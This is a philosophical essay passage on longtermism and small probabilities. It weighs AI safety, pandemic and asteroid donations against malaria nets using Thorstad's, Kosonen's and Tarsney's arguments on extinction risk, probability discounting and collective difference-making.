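David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* explains why a constant risk makes such a difference. Let v be the value of a century of human existence and r the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r.

If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f of its size and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the gain is f × v, whatever the value of r. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one more century, because humanity would face the same risk again in the next one.

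If later centuries are more valuable than this one, reducing risk is worth more, but mainly when the risk is low. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 50,000 present centuries if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 if it is 20%.

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies this reasoning to the pandemic estimates that Kosonen uses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that only a pandemic could stop ten billion people from living on Earth for a million years. Their two models with lower risk estimates imply that preventing pandemics costs between $18 and $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad instead assumes a total risk of 20% per century and spending that reduces the pandemic risk only in this century, which raises the cost under the same models to between $35,000 and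 $3.1 million. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

Longtermists who accept that existential risk is high today can reply that it will not stay high. The time of perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but will be fairly safe once it has learned. Kosonen mentions that this hypothesis, if true, would strengthen the case for reducing existential risk. The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to give up a great deal to survive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

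The next table gives Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period. The values are in centuries of human existence.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would make the risk many times lower. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail, on economic grounds, that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of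 danger, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. Safety research can also create risks. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And nations may underinvest in safety, because each would suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe.

Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. It is hard to see how a colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth, or keep out an engineered pathogen. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are probably millennia away. So for the next few centuries, space settlement does not solve the problem of a short future, even if it could eventually make the population enormous.

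Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the dangerous period. A forum reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, relies partly on this possibility. If people build a superintelligence and survive, it might permanently suppress the other dangers. The reply also distinguishes risks that recur, such as nuclear war, from transitions that humanity goes through once. If superintelligence is dangerous mainly while people are first developing it, we should not assume the same AI risk in every later century. The reply gives a 5 or 10% probability to some development that secures humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why 5% and not 0.5%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement. The difference hardly matters for the AI donation, since both numbers are far above Buffon's threshold and either would make the expected future enormous.

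Uncertainty about the level of risk also makes long futures more likely than Thorstad's constant rate suggests. The forum reply cites the Stern Review on climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000. But someone who thinks 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely should put that chance at about 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate, so a threshold that seemed to exclude such a long future no longer does.

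These replies do not show that the danger will pass, but Kosonen needs only a non-negligible chance that it will. Thorstad's doubts matter more to people who ignore tiny probabilities than to people who maximise expected value, who can consider lasting safety extremely unlikely and still let it dominate the calculation. Someone with Buffon's threshold can count it only if they give it a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis of lasting safety lacks good support, but a poorly supported hypothesis can still be much more probable than that.

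In *Longtermist Myopia*, Askell and Neth (2025) argue that even people who care as much about the future as the present have reasons to focus on the near-term effects of their actions. One reason is that an action's effects, including those we can predict, diffuse over time. Others are moral uncertainty and both optimism and pessimism about existential risk. Diffusion seems less of a problem for preventing extinction than for most attempts to shape the future, because extinction is permanent. But a constant risk of extinction has a similar effect, since the benefit of surviving one catastrophe lasts only until the next.

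### Newer costs and population projections

Two of Kosonen's inputs have changed, but neither change affects the ranking of the two donations. The $4,000 per life comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell's figures for 2020, and Thorstad cites a 2021 estimate of $5,000. At that price Shivani saves two lives with nets, which slightly helps the case for AI safety. Kosonen's population of 11 billion comes from a 2019 United Nations projection. According to Population Connection's *Population collapse?*, the UN now projects a peak of just over 10 billion. If the population stayed at 10 billion and the risk at 1 in 6 per century, the AI donation would add about 6.9 lives, not 7.6.

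A long population decline after the peak could reduce the number of people in the far future. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, calculate that if fertility everywhere converged to 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, births would fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, and fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. If births averaged 100 million a year over the next century, at most 20 billion of those people would belong to Kosonen's far future. The AI donation would then add at most two lives, about as many as the nets at GiveWell's 2021 price and fewer than at its 2020 price. Other extinction risks would reduce the number further.

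AI safety might still be the better donation in that case. Counting the eight billion people alive today, whom a catastrophe would kill, adds another 0.8 lives to the donation's expected benefit. Kosonen notes that near-term benefits like this can justify reducing existential risk even if longtermism is false.

Geruso and Spears accept that the decline may not be permanent, citing a forecast with a 90% chance that fertility stays below replacement until 2300. The remaining 10% chance of a recovery is far too large for any proposed threshold to exclude. If a recovery held the population at 10 billion while the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, this possibility would add about seven billion lives to the expected future. That would bring the AI donation back to roughly 2.5 lives at most. AI safety would win by a wide margin in a world of falling fertility only if there were a non-negligible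 chance that both the population recovers and the danger passes.

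## Whether one person's small chance of making a difference may be ignored

Shivani's best option for reducing extinction risk lowers it by only 1 in 10 billion. According to the No Difference Argument, she should ignore such a small chance of making a difference and pay for malaria nets, no matter how likely extinction is or how many people might otherwise live.

She would ignore all three of her longtermist options if she used Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 or Condorcet's of 1 in 144,768. Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion excludes only asteroid detection, where her chance of making a difference is 1 in 33 quadrillion. Her chance is 40 times Monton's threshold for pandemic prevention (1 in 50 trillion) and 200,000 times for AI safety. So the argument works against AI safety only if the threshold is much higher than Monton's.

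Even if the risk from AI is Ord's 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000, Shivani's chance of making a difference rises only to 1 in 100 million, which Buffon and Condorcet would still ignore. But the argument doesn't apply to everyone. On the original assumptions, a donor with about $700 million could pass Condorcet's threshold alone, and Kosonen notes that some people may have a non-negligible influence through their work.

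### Ignoring states of the world

The rule that fits this argument best is state discounting, which ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. One sets aside every state with a probability below the threshold and then proceeds as in naive discounting, except that the ignored states can break ties. Kosonen divides the possible states by whether Shivani's donation affects an AI catastrophe:

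| | Doom regardless | Shivani decides | Safe regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.001 | 10^-10 | about 0.999 |
| AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If Shivani's threshold is above 10^-10, she ignores the middle column, and her donation to AI safety changes nothing in the other two. The nets save two lives for certain (Kosonen rounds down from 2.5), so she should choose them, and longtermism is false in her situation.

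For this to work, she has to measure each option's gain over doing nothing. If she calculated total values instead, dropping the middle column and rescaling would raise the probability of safety by almost 1 in 10 billion for the AI donation but not for the nets. This would restore nearly all of the benefit she meant to ignore.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) questions this focus on the difference one makes. Humanity may survive or die out whatever Shivani does, and her donation shifts a little probability from one outcome to the other. A tiny probability appears only when we ask what she herself changes, but Tarsney thinks we should care about how things turn out. Tarsney grants that people who dislike gambling on tiny probabilities will usually also dislike giving up two lives for a tiny shift in probability, so the intuition behind the argument remains.

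### Dividing the states

Kosonen first replies that no way of dividing the states is both principled and free of paradox. The table above singles out AI catastrophes regardless of how they happen or how bad they are, which seems arbitrary. Finer divisions cause the same trouble for states as for outcomes. Shivani might be likely to prevent some catastrophe, yet ignore that chance because each particular version of the catastrophe is improbable. This can happen even if we separate states only when their outcomes differ in value. Dividing states by value also violates statewise dominance. In Kosonen's example, the rule ranks one space programme above another that does at least as well in every state and better in some.

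The three-state division does not avoid this, though Kosonen leaves open whether some other division does. For example, one donation might save a life if a certain improbable event occurs, while a second would save the same life in that event and also prevent an AI catastrophe that the event would cause. The second is plainly better. But because the second donation affects whether the catastrophe happens, Shivani ignores the whole event when she evaluates that donation, including the life saved. She doesn't ignore the event when she evaluates the first, so she ranks the first higher.

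Comparing the options directly with one another, without a baseline, leads to cycles. Suppose Shivani puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and ignores states with a probability below 2%, an unrealistically high threshold. The nets save two lives and leave the risk at 5%. "Pure" AI safety lowers it to 3%. "Mixed" AI safety lowers it to 4% and saves one life. She compares them two at a time:

| Options | Doom either way | Choice decides | Safe either way | Better option |
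|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure AI safety or nets | 3% | 2%, counted | 95% | Pure AI safety |
| Nets or mixed AI safety | 4% | 1%, ignored | 95% | Nets |
| Mixed or pure AI safety | 3% | 1%, ignored | 96% | Mixed AI safety |

In the first comparison, a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe outweighs saving two lives. In the second and third, she ignores the difference in risk, so saving two lives is better than saving one, and saving one is better than saving none. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever option she picks, she prefers another. The same cycle arises with a realistic threshold, such as Buffon's, if pure AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, mixed AI safety lowers it by half as much, and the catastrophe is bad enough.

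If Shivani divides the states by looking at all three options together, the 2% splits into two states of 1% each. She ignores both and chooses the nets. With only the nets and pure AI safety available, she would choose pure AI safety, so adding a second AI option that she doesn't take changes her choice to the nets.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, describes a rule that captures the No Difference Argument without dividing up states. It orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the options percentile by percentile. The nets are better by two lives at every percentile except in a range 1 in 10 billion wide, where humanity survives with the AI donation and dies out without it. The rule ignores ranges this narrow, so it favours the nets.

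This rule produces cycles too. Suppose humanity is certain to survive, and Shivani can repeatedly give up a 1 in 10 billion chance of survival for a benefit worth two lives. Under the rule, each trade is worth making. After 10 billion trades, humanity is certain to die out, and she has gained benefits worth 20 billion lives. If survival was worth more than that, she would rather have what she started with. Tarsney proves that any rule that always ranks a sure improvement above a small enough shift in probability has such cycles, provided that every outcome could be better or worse and a minimal dominance principle holds. Tarsney considers this a serious drawback, although a cycle with billions of steps would be hard to exploit.

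### The asteroid nobody stops

In Kosonen's second reply, different people face similar trades. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many agents each have a defence system with a tiny chance of success, and one will probably succeed if enough of them try. Each attempt uses a few resources. Each agent ignores the state in which their own attempt makes the difference, and in every other state the attempt only wastes resources, so nobody tries and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

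Rethink Priorities gives a version with numbers, from the philosopher Richard Chappell. A billion missiles each have a 1 in a billion chance of hitting the asteroid, and the threshold for ignoring a chance is 1 in 100 million. Each person with a missile therefore treats their own chance as zero, even though firing all the missiles would give a 63% chance of at least one hit if the chances are independent.

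Derek Parfit called such cases each-we dilemmas, in which if each of us does better by a theory's standards, we together do worse by them. They can arise even when everyone is an altruist who accepts the same moral theory, whereas people in a prisoner's dilemma do badly because they have different, selfish aims. People who maximise expected utility avoid the disaster, because saving the Earth is so valuable that even a tiny chance of success justifies acting. Parfit defended voting with the same argument, but someone who ignores tiny probabilities can't use it.

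Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities must accept collective difference-making to avoid the disaster. This principle requires them to consider the choices of others and ask whether everyone together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Shivani and other donors together plausibly have such a chance, so she shouldn't ignore her part in it. If collective difference-making is implausible, discounting leads to each-we dilemmas and is implausible too. Kosonen concludes that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism in either case.

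Collective difference-making still lets us refuse to pay Pascal's mugger. Whether he has magical powers doesn't depend on how many people pay him, so more payments don't make it more likely that anyone gets the reward.

### From one person's choices to everyone's

Monton and Nicholas Smith already accept a similar principle for one person's repeated choices. They hold that we should evaluate relevantly similar choices together and ignore a possibility only if its total probability across those choices is below the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to seat belts. The risk of dying in any one mile of driving may be negligible, but the lifetime risk is about 1 in 100, so a driver should adopt a policy of wearing a seat belt. The essay extends this reasoning to donors, whose small gifts are part of humanity's total spending on existential risk.

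A commenter on the essay rejects this extension. If I talk myself out of wearing a seat belt today, I may do the same tomorrow, so today's decision affects the total risk. I have far less influence over what other donors do. Monton and Smith also assume that a rational person can commit to later choices, but Shivani can't commit other people to theirs. So collective difference-making needs a separate justification, and Kosonen considers several.

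One is that groups can have reasons to act, even if they have never coordinated, and that their members then have reasons to do their part. Another comes from Julia Nefsky, who holds that people can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, gives the example of consumer choices that together affect poverty and exploitation, although a single purchase seems to change nothing. Her account of helping applies when it is still undecided whether the outcome will occur and whether enough people will contribute, and when their contributions could determine the outcome. *What Is the Point of Helping?* discusses such a case, in which many people can relieve the suffering of the wounded in a desert although no single contribution makes a difference. Shivani's situation seems to meet these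 conditions. But Nefsky once wrote that a case like the asteroid one, where each person has a tiny chance of triggering the result whatever others do, doesn't seem to be a case of collective harm.

Rule-consequentialists would tell everyone to follow the rules whose acceptance has the best consequences, and these would presumably include trying to stop the asteroid. Evidential decision theory gives a different reason to try, but only if one's own choice is strong evidence of what others will do. On this theory, the best act is the one with the best expected outcome given that one performs it, even if the act doesn't cause that outcome. If Shivani resembles other donors closely enough, her giving is evidence that they will give too, and the probability of success given her donation may then exceed the threshold.

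Collective difference-making also has problems. It is unclear whether small children, animals, AI systems and distant aliens count as agents. The principle also violates separability, because whether one should try to stop the asteroid depends on how many others, perhaps very far away, face similar choices. Excluding distant agents replaces this problem with another. Suppose each of many planets faces its own asteroid and has one defence system that will probably fail. If the inhabitants of each planet ignore the others, nobody tries and every planet is lost, although at least one would probably have survived if all had tried.

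We also have little idea how many such choices other agents face. Suppose there is a tiny probability that countless agents face them. Ignoring that possibility seems right if I already ignore it, because I am then considering only a small number of agents, but wrong if I take it seriously, because the number is then large.

If many people each take a small chance of making a difference, there may be few small probabilities left to ignore. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton worries that people who maximise expected utility will probably end up poor and close to death. That is a good reason for caution when one person gambles with one life, but a weaker one when many people take independent chances to benefit the world, because a few of them will probably succeed. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would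 want us to maximise expected value consistently once they consider the whole series of decisions.

### Testing the dilemma

Even if we accept collective difference-making, whether the collective chance is large enough depends on the cause and the threshold. The next table uses the same estimates of risk and cost as for Shivani's donation.

| Cause | Total spending | Reduction in risk | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
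|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
| Pandemic prevention | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |
| Asteroid detection | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |

Kosonen calls the AI estimate conservative. With Ord's 1 in 10 risk, the same billion dollars would reduce the risk by 1 in 1,000, well above Buffon's threshold. With the lower risk, donors would have to spend $10 billion to reach that threshold, if each further billion reduces the risk as much as the first. A field that spent $100 million a year would need about seven years to reach Condorcet's threshold and a century to reach Buffon's. Collective difference-making includes no rule for how many years of spending to add together, although whether Shivani may ignore her donation's effect could depend on that number.

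A commenter on the forum *Summary* of Kosonen's paper rejects the principle itself. The commenter argues that consequentialists compare the options available to them, and Shivani can't choose what all donors do, so the collective probability doesn't describe any of her options. The commenter objects to rule-consequentialism on the same grounds, since the fact that a rule would work well if everyone followed it is no reason to follow it when one can't make everyone do so. The commenter finds evidential decision theory more plausible, but thinks only correlations with agents across a vast multiverse would make enough difference. The commenter thinks such a multiverse probably exists, and so finds longtermism fairly plausible even for people who ignore small probabilities.

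If this objection succeeds, Kosonen's argument depends on each-we dilemmas making discounting implausible. It can't rest on a general requirement that a theory work well whenever everyone follows it. The commenter cites Joseph Mendola's argument that no theory could meet that requirement, because aliens or machines might punish people for following any given theory. But the asteroid case involves no outside interference. If one person controlled all billion missiles, discounting would allow her to fire them, since together they have a 63% chance of success. If a billion people with her aims and beliefs each control one missile, discounting rules out firing. Dividing control changes neither what is at stake nor what the missiles can do, so it is hard to see why it should matter. This is a serious problem for discounting, though someone who cares only about what they can change might accept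 it.

People who ignore one person's small chance of making a difference would have to accept similar conclusions elsewhere. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for the usual longtermist projects without also undermining the case for voting, wearing seat belts or building safer nuclear reactors.

Rethink Priorities distinguishes known chances from vague credences, and this might offer a way to avoid both sides of Kosonen's dilemma. We could count each missile's known chance of success while rounding down the vague probability that $10,000 prevents an AI catastrophe. But we may know more about what a large programme could achieve than about what any one donation to it could. If every donor rounds down, the programme gets no money, and we face the each-we dilemma again.

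### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney's 2026 book offers Shivani a reason to count her small chance of making a difference, and this reason doesn't depend on other donors. Tarsney rejects fanaticism because of the trades it recommends in St Petersburg cases, and rejects a fully general anti-fanaticism because it leads to cyclic preferences. Tarsney thinks rationality permits many attitudes between these extremes. One person may set a ceiling on utility so high that it almost never affects their choices, and another may set a much lower one. A third may have no settled preference between a sure benefit and a tiny chance of a vast one. So far, this view allows Shivani to choose the nets.

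But her choice affects only a small part of what is valuable in the world. She doesn't know how many people and animals lived in the past, or how good their lives were. Tarsney shows that enough uncertainty of this kind can make the option with the higher expected value better by stochastic dominance, which most plausible decision theories respect. If the prize is enormous and extreme values elsewhere are not too improbable, this happens roughly when

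p > s / R,

where p is the long shot's probability of success, s is the sure gain, and R is the interquartile range of the value that one can't affect, meaning the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles.

Suppose the world's possible total value spans a range of trillions of lives. Saving two lives for certain moves every possible total up by two, which raises the probability of reaching any given total by about one in a trillion. The long shot moves some probability from low totals to very high ones. If it raises the probability of reaching every total by more than saving the two lives does, it is better by stochastic dominance, without any assumption about how much weight tiny probabilities deserve.

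For Shivani, s is 2.5 and p is 1 in 10 billion, so R would have to exceed 25 billion lives. If survival has only a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a vast future, p falls to 1 in a trillion and R would have to exceed 2.5 trillion. Tarsney estimates that our uncertainty about past human lives is at least billions of lives, and more if animals are included. Tarsney's estimates for a $3,500 donation fall on both sides of the threshold, but Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would very likely favour reducing existential risk.

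This argument assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of all lives. It also, oddly, makes Shivani's choice depend on her ignorance about prehistoric animals. Still, tail discounters who use the tie-breaker can't easily reject the argument, since their rule respects stochastic dominance. Kosonen shows that the forms of state discounting that compare options directly violate stochastic dominance. Their defenders can therefore avoid Tarsney's conclusion, but only because their rule sometimes prefers a plainly worse option.

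When p is well below s / R, stochastic dominance doesn't require us to take the long shot, however large the prize. For instance, you could conceivably be an asymptomatic carrier of a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity. Maximising expected value might require you never to go to a restaurant or a concert again. The chance that staying home would save humanity is so small that Tarsney's view allows you to go.
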